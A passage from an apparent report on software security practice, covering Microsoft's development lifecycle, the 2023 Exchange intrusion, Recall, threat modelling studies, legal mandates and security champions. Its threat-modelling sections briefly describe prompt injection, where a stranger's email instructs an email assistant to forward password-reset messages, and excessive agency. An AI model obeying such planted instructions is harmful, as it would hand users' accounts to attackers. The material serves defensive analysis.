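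Microsoft left no products out of the process for comparison. Oracle is the nearest thing to a control group, but a single rival can differ from Microsoft in many ways. Fuzzing by an outsider is more persuasive, because the outsider can run the same test on different releases without relying on Microsoft's records. Steve Lipner's *A Decade of SDL* cites such tests by the researcher Dan Kaminsky, which found significantly fewer flaws.

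The mandate probably reduced flaws, because the counts fell in several products that changed in different ways. The evidence doesn't show how large the reduction was, or whether it came from the threat models, the tools, the training or the attention of the company's most powerful manager. The counts also cover only mistakes, so they leave out features that are dangerous when they work as intended, such as a chatbot that gives a customer's correct address to her former partner.

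### A warning that threatened a contract

In 2016, while investigating an attack on a large technology company, Microsoft engineer Andrew Harris found a flaw in a Microsoft login product. The product let a company's staff sign in once and then use nearly all the programs they needed. The flaw allowed an intruder who had stolen a key from the login server to pose as anyone on the staff. ProPublica reported in June 2024 that Harris tried repeatedly to get the flaw fixed and that the company rebuffed him "at every step".

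Harris had a temporary solution, but it required customers to switch off the single login, one of the product's most popular features. According to CPO Magazine's summary, he alleged that Microsoft was preparing a major bid for the US government's cloud computing work, and that a product leader told him acknowledging the flaw would shake customers' confidence. The company would develop a long-term workaround instead. Harris warned some of the most exposed customers himself and oversaw the fix for the New York Police Department. ProPublica reported that he left in August 2020, months before it emerged that Russian hackers had used the flaw to take data from federal agencies in the SolarWinds campaign.

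The account of the managers' motives comes mainly from Harris, and the product leader might remember the conversation differently. But Microsoft did not challenge ProPublica's findings, according to SC Media's *Vulnerability in SolarWinds hack dismissed by Microsoft*. ProPublica's *The Big Story* (2024) recalled that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that hackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. His statement can be true only if the definition of a vulnerability excludes what Harris found. Under the same definition, the flaw would not appear in any count of vulnerabilities, and a product team could file it as harmless. The SDL's final review was meant to catch such decisions, which is presumably why it re-examined bugs that a team had reclassified.

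### The Review Board's verdict

The most authoritative criticism came from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to investigate major incidents. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

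The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the attack to a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Anyone who held the key could forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft meant to retire it in March 2021, but that year, after a large outage, the company stopped replacing such keys by hand and had no automatic system to do it. A separate error meant that a key for consumer accounts also worked on the accounts of organisations. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft, using detailed logs for which it had paid extra. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the Board finished its work.

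The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It quoted Gates's 2002 email and concluded that the company had moved away from the principles in it. It advised Microsoft to consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved, and to assess and address security risks fully before deploying any feature. It also compared Microsoft unfavourably with other cloud providers, though it learned about their practices largely from interviews with those companies.

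None of this proves that the SDL had stopped working. The SDL governs how teams build software, and most of the failures were in how Microsoft ran its own systems, such as leaving an old key in use. The error that let one key open both kinds of account is closer to what the SDL covers, because a threat model of the login system should have covered what an attacker could do with a stolen key. A company can evidently keep a compulsory process for its developers while managers elsewhere put off security work that no one requires of them.

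### "Do security"

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it on 3 May 2024, a month after the Board's report came out. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, chief executive Satya Nadella (2024) told employees to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority, and said this would sometimes mean putting security above releasing new features. Part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against the company's security plans and milestones.

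A companion post, Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024), explained how the mandate would be carried out. It divided engineering work into six areas, including protecting identities and detecting threats. Most goals were absolute, such as strong login protection for "100% of user accounts". New deputy security chiefs would work with engineering teams and report to the top executives. Those executives would review progress every week, and the board of directors every quarter. Microsoft later made security a "Core Priority" in every employee's evaluation, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*. That change addresses a problem Ali and colleagues found at other companies, where staff advanced through launches and risked their promotion by delaying them.

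Microsoft did not stop development as it had in 2002, so engineers who had to "do security" still had AI features to deliver. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* cites this continued development in rejecting Microsoft's description of the initiative as the largest security engineering effort in history, and notes that the initiative coincided with a "mad rush to spread AI everywhere".

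### What Recall stored

Later in May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall for a new class of PCs with chips designed for AI. The feature took frequent snapshots of the screen, extracted the text and stored both on the computer, so the user could search for something half-remembered, such as a recipe or a sentence in a chat. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on every PC that supported it.

The store would hold whatever had appeared on the screen, including bank balances, medical letters and messages that the user had since deleted. Researchers who examined early versions found that the data had no strong protection once the user had logged in. Alexander Hagenah released a tool, TotalRecall, that made copying the data "trivially simple", according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. Thieves already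 use malware to search computers for passwords and documents, and Recall would have gathered the most valuable material in one place and indexed it.

On 13 June Microsoft withdrew the planned general release and limited Recall to members of the Windows Insider programme, who test unfinished software, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags*. ProPublica published Harris's story that morning. Brad Smith was also due to discuss the Review Board's findings before a House committee that day, and had submitted written testimony (Smith (2024), *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). Nothing published shows whether the hearing, the researchers or the press did most to change the plan.

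The redesign took months, and the general release came almost a year late. Slashdot lists the main changes: Microsoft encrypted the data, required users to verify their identity through Windows Hello (with a face, fingerprint or PIN), improved the filtering of sensitive material such as financial details, and left the feature off unless the user turned it on. In September 2024 Microsoft said it would keep the snapshots in a protected enclave, an area of memory isolated from the rest of Windows. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes Microsoft comparing this to a locked box that opens only with the user's permission.

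In 2026 Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, a tool that can extract data from the redesigned Recall. He told reporters that "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early". He objects to how Recall handles data outside the vault, not to the encryption. TechSpot's *Open source tool decrypts all private data collected* noted that his first tool had prompted the redesign. This time Microsoft knows of the finding but does not class it as a problem, according to Windows Report's *Windows Recall Security Concerns Return After TotalRecall Tool Release*. It is still much harder to steal data from the second version than from the first, and far fewer people are exposed because users have to opt in.

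Written abuse cases show what the redesign did and didn't address:

- A thief tricks the user into running a malicious program, which copies the history. Encryption and the enclave make this much harder, though Hagenah's second tool suggests that they don't rule it out.
- A man who knows his partner's PIN unlocks her computer and searches months of her messages. A login check gives her less protection from him than from a stranger.
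- A woman sends a friend a message that is set to disappear, and the friend's computer keeps a snapshot of it. The friend can turn Recall off, but the sender has no say and may never know.

Microsoft may change Recall further. In January 2026, Windows Central reported that the company was rethinking the feature and its wider AI plans for Windows, as GeekWire noted.

### How the first design got through

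The SDL, as Lipner and Howard described it in 2005, would have covered Recall, if only because Recall handles personal information. It would have required a threat model at the design stage and an independent review two to six months before completion. Since Microsoft planned to release Recall in June 2024, the review would have fallen between December 2023 and April 2024, before the public announcement. Within weeks of that announcement, outsiders exposed a weakness in the design.

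Microsoft has not published a threat model or final review of that first design, so the rest is conjecture. The company may have changed the process since 2005 or given Recall an exemption. Reviewers may have raised the problem and been overruled, or managers may have known of it and judged it acceptable. Any of the five meanings of "skipped" could fit, except perhaps a complete absence of testing, which would be surprising at a company with so many security staff.

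A more specific guess is that the threat model excluded the attack. Operating systems have traditionally let programs read the files of the user who runs them. Under that rule, malware that copies the Recall history does only what the user could do, so a reviewer looking for broken rules would find nothing to report. Microsoft's attitude to the 2026 tool and Smith's statement to Congress about the flaw Harris found both fit this explanation. But the rule made more sense when a user's files held only what the user had chosen to save. Recall let a thief gain more from the same access, so checking for broken rules was a poor way to judge the danger.

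Commercial pressure probably played some part, since a new class of PC needs a feature that older machines lack, and a feature that is off by default makes a weaker advertisement. No document or witness has yet connected that pressure to a decision about Recall's security. If managers wanted to save time, they lost far more than they saved. Testers could have written a tool like Hagenah's in a few days. Microsoft would still have had to redesign Recall, but it could have done so before the announcement, without breaking a public promise.

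Recall is a weak test of the Secure Future Initiative because its design must have been close to final by the time Nadella told staff to put security above new features. His instruction still applied to the announcement, which Microsoft could have postponed but did not. The case is better evidence about the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Microsoft had run for two decades.

### What the Secure Future Initiative measures

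Microsoft publishes regular progress reports on the initiative. The second, *Securing our future* (2025), put the work done by then at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. That figure measures effort rather than results. The most recent figures come from *Securing our future* (2026), published in July.

| Figure reported in July 2026 | What it measures |
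|---|---|
| More than 99% of full-time employees completed security training | Activity |
| 1.4 million unused apps removed | Activity |
| More than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source components fixed | Activity |
| 99.97% of user and device pairs have login protection that resists phishing | Coverage of a defence |
| 83% of software build systems cannot fetch components from unapproved sources | Coverage of a defence |
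| Engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings of an AI system that looks for weaknesses | Accuracy of a tool |

The coverage figures matter most. Attackers often get into companies with stolen passwords, and phishing-resistant login blocks many of these attacks, so near-complete coverage is a real gain. But if Microsoft had a million user-device pairs, 99.97% coverage would leave 300 without this protection.

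The activity figures are harder to interpret. By May 2024 Microsoft had removed 730,000 apps, and the total has since almost doubled. That could mean the company has become more thorough, or that it keeps producing apps that nobody uses. A count of repaired flaws is also ambiguous, because it rises when there are more flaws to repair. The 90% figure shows that the AI system raises few false alarms, but a system that found only one flaw in ten could score just as well.

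Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) also lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress. The company set these goals itself, and progress against its plans also determines part of its leaders' pay. An executive could meet every milestone and still preside over a serious breach, or approve a feature as vulnerable as the first version of Recall.

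Company leaders say they are seeing results from the initiative, according to *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026). Nadella has meanwhile appointed Hayete Gallot to run security and moved Charlie Bell, who had led the initiative, to a post overseeing engineering quality, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*.

Microsoft could publish figures that measure outcomes more directly than the July figures do. It could report how many intrusions succeeded each year, how long each lasted, and how many its own staff noticed before a customer did, none of which the July figures include. The last number would address the Review Board's criticism that the State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. For new features, the most informative number, also missing in July, would be how many launches Microsoft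 had postponed or redesigned after a security review.

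## Threat modelling: a field study, experiments and legal mandates

Microsoft's central security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of its compulsory process, but the company published no figures on how well the technique itself worked. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen noticed this gap and, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), tested the technique on students. Other researchers have studied threat modelling among the people who defend New York City's networks, and a related exercise among staff at Google. Lawmakers have made something close to a threat model compulsory for medical devices in the United States, and will soon do so for most connected products in the European Union.

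### A session on an email assistant

Suppose a company is building an assistant that reads its user's inbox, summarises new messages and sends replies when asked. Adam Shostack, who led Microsoft's work on threat modelling, organised the exercise around four questions, according to *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020).

The team starts by asking "What are we building?" and answers with a data flow diagram of nine elements. Two are people outside the system (the user and anyone who sends her email), one is a program (the assistant) and one is a data store (the mailbox). The other five are flows: email arriving in the mailbox, email passing to the assistant, the user's requests, the assistant's summaries and the replies it sends.

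Next comes "What can go wrong?" Microsoft's technique answers with six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as somebody else | A fraudster writes under the name of the user's manager, and the assistant marks the message as urgent |
| Tampering | Alters data | An intruder changes the bank details on a stored invoice before the assistant quotes them |
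| Repudiation | Denies having done something | A user says she never asked for an insulting reply, and no log shows whether she did |
| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | A reply to one client quotes a message from another |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | Somebody sends 50,000 long emails, and the assistant spends its whole budget reading them |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | A stranger's email tells the assistant to forward password-reset messages, and it obeys |

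The team checks outside people for spoofing and repudiation, data flows and stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and programs for all six categories. That still leaves 28 combinations for this small diagram, each with its own checklist of more specific threats.

In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", the team might let the assistant draft replies but not send them, or write ordinary code that allows replies only to the original sender. The last question, "Did we do a good enough job?", is the hardest because a team can't easily see which threats it has missed.

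Prompt injection is in the table, under elevation of privilege, because it is already a familiar attack. The six categories would not suggest it to a team that had never heard of it. A method based on STRIDE missed it when Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three methods designed for AI systems, in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They applied the methods to a company's software that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, and compared the results with a well-known list of ten risks for products built on language models. Nine of the risks were relevant. The STRIDE-based method covered three of them, and the other two methods covered four each, including prompt injection.

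None of the three methods identified "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model more power to act than it needs. For an assistant that can send email, this may be the most important risk on the list. The study covers a single system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks. The company still learned from the exercise, and one of its developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

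### The New York field study

The best-known field trial of threat modelling was at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the networks of a city government with 300,000 employees. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a threat modelling method to 25 of the command's 67 staff, none of whom had applied one before (*The Battle for New York*, 2018).

The method, called Center of Gravity, comes from military planning. Each person names the objective of their work and the one asset on which everything else depends. They list what that asset does, what it needs to work, and what could stop it. Then they ask who or what could take advantage of each weakness, including hackers and careless colleagues, and write a defence plan.

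Training began with a one-hour class, in which staff practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and on an invented online shop. Each then had up to an hour to apply the method to their own job, and took 37 minutes on average. An instructor repeated their ideas back to them but added none.

The 25 plans contained 147 defensive measures. The participants estimated that 33% of these were new, 31% would improve an existing defence and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders at the organisation judged that 16 of the plans were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

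Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 said they had made the method's ideas part of their daily routine, and 21 said they had put at least one of their measures into effect. Four of the five who had not adopted the method said they were too busy with urgent work. After 120 days the researchers used logs and incident reports to check three of the measures:

- Staff had installed 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical, and the staff responded to them.
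- Staff had turned on multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, for a trial group of 80 accounts. It stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- The city had paid outside researchers to look for flaws in one of its web services for 24 hours. Seventeen took part and found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public server, which the city fixed.

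The login result is the most convincing. An attacker who reaches the second step has presumably entered the right password, so without that step the five accounts would probably have been lost. The figure of 541 is harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many attempts there were before the sensors were installed, and some of the 541 may have come from existing infections. The engineer in charge of the sensors said that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but that doesn't show how many would have.

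Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group, because they were working in a live organisation and could not spare staff for one. The city might therefore have adopted multi-factor login, wider monitoring and paid bug hunts anyway, since security specialists routinely recommend them. During the study, the city's newly created Cyber Command also absorbed the department where the research had begun, and a new organisation often gets money and attention that the old one lacked. Participants volunteered, so they were probably keener than their colleagues.

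The timing suggests that threat modelling contributed to the adoption of these measures. The organisation had long followed the usual security standards without adopting them, and within a week of the sessions six participants were using a meeting-room wall to display urgent priorities from their plans. Training half the staff six months later than the rest would have given clearer evidence, but the result might still have been inconclusive because there were so few people and ideas could have spread between the groups.

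The result is also hard to apply to AI features because the New York staff were employed to defend the city's systems and had no launch to delay. The agile software group that returned to its old habits after a security audit had features to deliver. Thirty days is also too short to show that a habit will last. The main reason the New York staff gave for not adopting the method was that they were too busy with urgent work, and many product teams always are.

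### How many threats people miss

Log files can show which attacks a new defence stopped, but not which threats the planners overlooked. To identify those, researchers need a correct answer to compare against. Scandariato and colleagues worked one out for a digital newspaper system and gave the system to 57 master's students to analyse over three years.

In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version with no security built in. On average, a team spent 25 person-hours, found 21 genuine threats, overlooked 39 and reported five that were wrong. Teams found an average of 1.8 genuine threats an hour, excluding time spent writing up the results. Precision, the share of reported threats that were genuine, averaged 81%. Recall, the share of genuine threats that the team reported, averaged 36%. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with some security controls and had slightly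 lower precision (76%) and recall (31%).

The threats the students wrote down were mostly right, but on average the students missed about two-thirds of those they should have found. Teams varied widely. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats.

The students didn't seem to notice how much they had missed. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they still seemed unaware of the gaps when discussing their work at their final exams. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them. If a manager asks several teams whether their threat models are complete, the team with the worst model may therefore give the most confident answer.

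Professionals might do better, though the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most. The 36% may also understate the share of threats the technique misses, because the researchers counted only threats that appear in its own checklists. Prompt injection, for example, was not in the checklists at the time, so it could not count as overlooked.

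Even so, a partial threat model can be useful. When the third-year teams first wrote security requirements, before they learned about the threats, they assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, encrypted connections, sessions that expired and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try, but the later requirements addressed specific threats that the teams had just described.

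### Attack trees and misuse cases

Teams can also look for threats without checklists. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, such as getting the user's password-reset emails, and branches into the ways to achieve it: stealing the mailbox password, planting an instruction in a message, or bribing somebody at the email provider. Each branch divides into smaller steps. A misuse case, which is nearly the same as an abuse case, starts with a legitimate function instead.

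In 2009 Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre compared attack trees and misuse cases in experiments with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues, attack trees seemed to produce more threats, though nobody checked whether those threats were correct or relevant. The students liked both techniques equally. Opdahl and Sindre later repeated the comparison with two colleagues, this time studying professionals at their workplace. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) reports that attack trees again tended to produce more threats. Sindre and Opdahl had helped to develop misuse cases, so they had no obvious reason to favour attack trees.

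But misuse cases led the professionals to threats from earlier stages of development, and the researchers recommend using both. For an AI feature, these early threats may be more useful than a longer list, because late design changes are so expensive.

Managers who judge threat modelling by its speed and the number of threats found can also reward the wrong work. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of STRIDE in industry. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats. Those who left risk until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

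### Showing harms to people who build with AI

A team without a security specialist may never hold a threat modelling session. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool meant for such teams to use while they are still writing a prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. The tool shows news reports about similar AI products that went wrong. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use or misuse the new feature, who else it might affect, and how it could harm them.

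The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google, mostly engineers and product managers. Each spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a different feature using Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than they had at first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer, so practice alone doesn't explain the gains.

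The tool also changed what people looked for. At first, most of them thought about ways the model could fail. Afterwards, more of them considered how people, including scammers and hackers, would use the model. One participant said he had begun by thinking about protecting the AI company and ended by thinking about users.

Seven raters judged the extra harms no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. However, the raters hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real improvement or decline. Participants also did the last task soon after using the tool, in the same session, and on a very similar product. The study measured whether participants could think of more harms, and none of them had to change a product or postpone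 a launch as a result.

### Threat models written by AI

If people miss two-thirds of the threats, a language model might find some of those they miss. The most favourable recent test is in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). It used two practice applications in which other developers had deliberately planted a total of 70 flaws, so tools could be scored against known flaws rather than an expert's opinion of what a good threat model should contain. The paper's own tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, anticipated 65 of the 70, while Microsoft's long-established, rule-based threat modelling tool anticipated 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in a practice bank's AI customer support, all of which the AI tool found in its best runs.

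The gap is smaller on equal terms. The score of 65 combines several runs, some with extra documentation, and the AI tool anticipated 53 when it had only the diagram. The researchers developed the winning tool themselves, and they didn't count threats that matched no known flaw. They argue, correctly, that such threats may still be valid, but a team that receives 500 plausible threats may act on none of them. The two applications might also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to limit the effect.

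*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models from six AI tools and found that they compared poorly with human ones, especially on the threats that only experts tend to find. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested models on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models usually did better, but still weren't reliable enough for the task. AI companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5, so these results may already be out of date.

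An AI tool could produce a first draft of a threat model with almost no effort from the team, which would remove one excuse for skipping the exercise. It would also let the team file a long, convincing document that none of them had thought about, which matters more when the law requires the document.

### Two laws that require a written analysis

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to new applications to sell medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, and a list of its software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The section doesn't mention threat modelling by name, but the FDA asks manufacturers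 in its guidance to include a threat model. The FDA can turn down an application that falls short, so the decision to release a device isn't the manufacturer's alone.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device. A manufacturer must assess the security risks of its product, use the assessment from planning to maintenance, and keep it in the product's technical file. These duties begin in December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. The largest fines are €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

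The European law will cover only some AI features. It lists browsers among the products that need closer attention, so the maker of an AI browser will have to write down what a malicious page could make the agent do. It generally wouldn't cover the shoe shop's chatbot, which exists only on a website.

The design duties in the European law are not yet in force, so they can't have reduced vulnerabilities. The American rule has had more time, but a count of reported flaws would be a poor measure of its effect. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so most devices in use may be older than the rule. The rule also requires manufacturers to give outsiders a way to report flaws, so the count should rise at first even if new devices are safer. Microsoft's figures for Windows had similar problems.

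### When the document becomes paperwork

Critics of such mandates expect companies to produce the document and change nothing else. The New York study partly supports them. Before the training, the organisation complied with federal, state and local security standards, yet it lacked multi-factor login on accounts that attackers were trying to enter. One participant said that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment", and about half were unsure which security policies or programmes applied.

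A regulator will also find it easier to see that a threat model exists than what is missing from it. The average student team in the STRIDE study handed in 26 threats, most of them correct, and an official reading the report might well have approved it without realising that it missed 39 others. Assumptions can also shorten the list. One team assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which removed some denial-of-service threats from the analysis. A company under pressure to launch could similarly assume that strangers' emails contain no instructions. X never mentioned Grok in its annual risk reports under another European law.

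Yet mandatory threat modelling doesn't have to be an empty exercise. The students also had to do it, because it counted towards their grade, and their security requirements still improved. They had to turn each threat into a requirement, and experts marked the results. In New York, leaders followed up the plans in two-week periods, so in both places somebody looked at what happened after the document was finished.

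The FDA examines the manufacturer's documentation before a device goes on sale. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most manufacturers will judge their own compliance, and authorities may look at the documentation only after something has gone wrong. The American rule is therefore more likely to change a launch, but it causes a delay that would be hard to impose on every chatbot and browser.

Regulators could test the quality of manufacturers' threat models by adapting the method that Adamov and colleagues used on practice applications. When a flaw is found in a product, an official could check whether the manufacturer's threat model had anticipated it. If a company's models had anticipated 16 of the 20 flaws later found in its products, the company was thinking about attackers, though it may have been slow to act. If they had anticipated only two, it probably wrote them just to meet the requirement.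 From December 2027 the European law will give officials access to the risk assessments and the reports of exploited flaws, the two records they need for this comparison.

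## Security champions and team workshops: what has been measured

A threat model can be out of date within a week if the team changes its design, so some companies also appoint security champions, developers who promote security part-time within their own teams. In the experiments on developers, asking them to look for security problems had a large effect. A champion can repeat that request at every planning meeting, even when the team would otherwise leave it out because of a tight schedule. Thousands of developers now hold the role, but most of the available figures describe what companies with champions do, and few measure whether their products are harder to attack.

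### What a champion does

At the shoe shop, the champion would be one of the developers who built the chatbot. When the team planned the order lookup, she would ask what happens if somebody enters another customer's order number. She would also review changes to the refund code, take a first look at warnings from scanning tools, and call in a security specialist when she couldn't solve a problem herself.

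Cankurt's *Building a Security Champions Program* recommends one champion for every 8 to 12 developers and puts the role at 10–20% of a champion's working time, though its sample job description allows only 5–10%. At 10–20%, a company with 100 developers and ten champions gives up the work of one or two full-time developers. That is a small loss for the company, but each champion's team loses half a day to a day of work every week, usually without a later deadline.

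Cankurt, who spent eight years selling security tools, advises companies to pick curious volunteers over senior engineers, who are often too busy. This advice comes from experience, but it fits the experiments, in which years of programming made little difference to whether people noticed a flaw. Synopsys, a software company, says some firms instead choose one or two people in each product group, or choose by technology or location.

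In *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (2017), Becker, Parkin and Sasse reanalysed a staff survey from a large organisation to consider how to choose security champions from the employees' side. Security managers usually write policies to fit the official description of how people work, which causes friction where the real work differs. One of the researchers wrote in a Bentham's Gaze post, *Find Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (2017), that they saw potential for employees to inform policy. On that view, a developer who complains that a security rule is unworkable may be a good candidate. The survey covered employees' dealings with security policy, so it can't show whether such a champion would prevent software flaws.

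A champion's main advantage over a visiting expert may be that colleagues already know her. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a literature review, reports that programmers are less likely to see a champion from their own team as an outsider who slows them down, but it cites only one paper for this.

### Higher scores for doing more

The most widely quoted evidence comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running survey of companies' software security work. Assessors interview a company's staff and score the company by how many activities on a standard list it carries out. The *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) from Black Duck, which sells the assessments, found that 80 of the 130 firms had champions, about 7,500 people in all. Those firms scored 25% higher on average than firms without champions.

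The score measures effort. The 126 activities include writing a security policy, running awareness training and hiring outsiders to attack the product. A firm gets the same credit for hiring attackers whether they find no flaws or a hundred. Three of the activities are setting up a champions group, training it and spotting new members. If a firm without champions carried out 40 activities, a score 25% higher would be 50, and the champions programme alone could account for up to three of the extra ten.

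The scores also don't show that champions cause the other activities. The report's summary states that a champions programme has "a measurable impact" on scores, but an appendix states that there isn't enough data to tell cause from effect. Older security programmes have higher scores and are more likely to include champions, so both may result from years of support by management. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the size of the difference. In one passage, more than 80% of the highest-scoring firms and 20% of the lowest-scoring firms have champions. In another, the figures are 88% and 38%.

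Other writers have made the finding sound stronger. Cankurt writes that BSIMM14 found 40–50% higher adoption of training in firms with champions. The report's summary and its appendix on champions do not include that figure, and say only that some training activities were more common in those firms. Information Security Buzz reports that 92% of the top-scoring firms in the next edition had champions, but the same objections apply to that figure.

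A longer study of the same survey has similar limits. Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, analysed 211 companies over 12 years. Companies with more security specialists and champions, counted together, carried out more of the activities that fall to a central security team, with a correlation of 0.69. (This explains about 48% of the variation, the square of the correlation, not 69% as the paper says.) The correlation was weaker for specialists alone (0.56) and for the number of developers (0.49), so champions may contribute to this work. But a company with more people working on security can be expected to do more security work. Migues helped to create BSIMM and worked for Synopsys, which published it at the time.

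The BSIMM14 report also contains a more useful comparison, but doesn't make it explicit. Assessors had visited 49 of the firms at least twice, with the first two visits nearly three years apart on average.

| Activity | Firms at first visit (of 49) | Firms at second visit (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or expanding a group of champions | 13 | 37 |
| Requiring security sign-off before release | 21 | 26 |
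| Writing attack patterns and abuse cases for likely attackers | 3 | 6 |
| Testing products with abuse cases | 0 | 0 |

Champions became almost three times as common, but none of the 49 firms began testing with abuse cases. In the next edition, summarised in Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 67 of 121 firms had champions and six tested with abuse cases. The assessors give credit only for work that a firm does widely and consistently, so a champion's occasional attacks on her team's product wouldn't count. Nearly all the 49 firms also hired outsiders to attack their products. Even so, firms have found it much easier to appoint champions than to make adversarial testing a routine part of development.

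### What companies choose to count

Companies that run champion programmes could look for an effect on their own products. Asthana and Ifland, writing for the software security group SAFECode, suggest five numbers for them to track:

- the share of the team that has had training with the champion's guidance;
- the same share among senior staff;
- the number of training modules that developers complete;
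- the number of basic questions that developers ask the champion;
- the number of flaws of a familiar kind that keep coming back.

Only the last of these concerns the product, so the others can improve while the product stays as weak as before. Fewer basic questions, for example, may mean that developers have learned the answers or that they have stopped asking. Asthana and Ifland warn that people can game purely quantitative measures, and recommend adding surveys and feedback.

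Cankurt suggests a better measure, which is how often flaws reach the public in teams with and without active champions. He predicts that teams with champions will have a lower rate after six months, but gives no results. He also says, based on reports from people who run such programmes, that teams with champions fix flaws 30–50% faster.

Even a careful company would find this comparison hard to interpret. Teams whose members volunteer as champions probably cared more about security beforehand, which would make champions look more effective than they are. A good champion also reports flaws that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so her team's count of known flaws may rise in the first few months, and the company could wrongly conclude that she had failed.

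### Five hours of workshops

The closest thing to a tested intervention is a set of workshops that teach a whole team to do some of a champion's work. Weir, Becker and Blair (*Incorporating software security*, 2022) tried them with 88 developers in eight organisations, ranging from a surveying company with 20 staff to a government department with 6,000. Researchers trained one or two people from each organisation for an hour or two, and those people then ran three sessions totalling about five hours.

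The first session was a game in which participants managed an imaginary product, chose among security improvements with different costs, and then learned which attacks their choices had stopped. Stopping every attack is almost impossible, so players learn that somebody has to decide which threats matter most.

In the second session the team answered the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" for its own product. Everyone then had three red and three black stickers to vote for the most likely threats and the most damaging ones. The votes gave the team a rough grid of likelihood and impact, from which it picked about four threats to deal with.

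The third session was about persuasion, with small groups each taking one of the chosen threats and working out how dealing with it would benefit the organisation. Weir and colleagues had noticed that product managers, who decide what developers spend their time on, respond poorly to warnings that something terrible will happen. Managers can easily compare two new features, but have trouble comparing a feature with a disaster that may never occur.

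The researchers interviewed some of the participants before the workshops and again about three months later. Two researchers read the transcripts and rated each team from 0 to 4 on two activities: assessing threats and involving product managers in security decisions. Teams scored 0 if nobody mentioned the activity, 1 if they knew of it, 2 if they had plans for it, 3 if they had done it and 4 if they did it in every new project.

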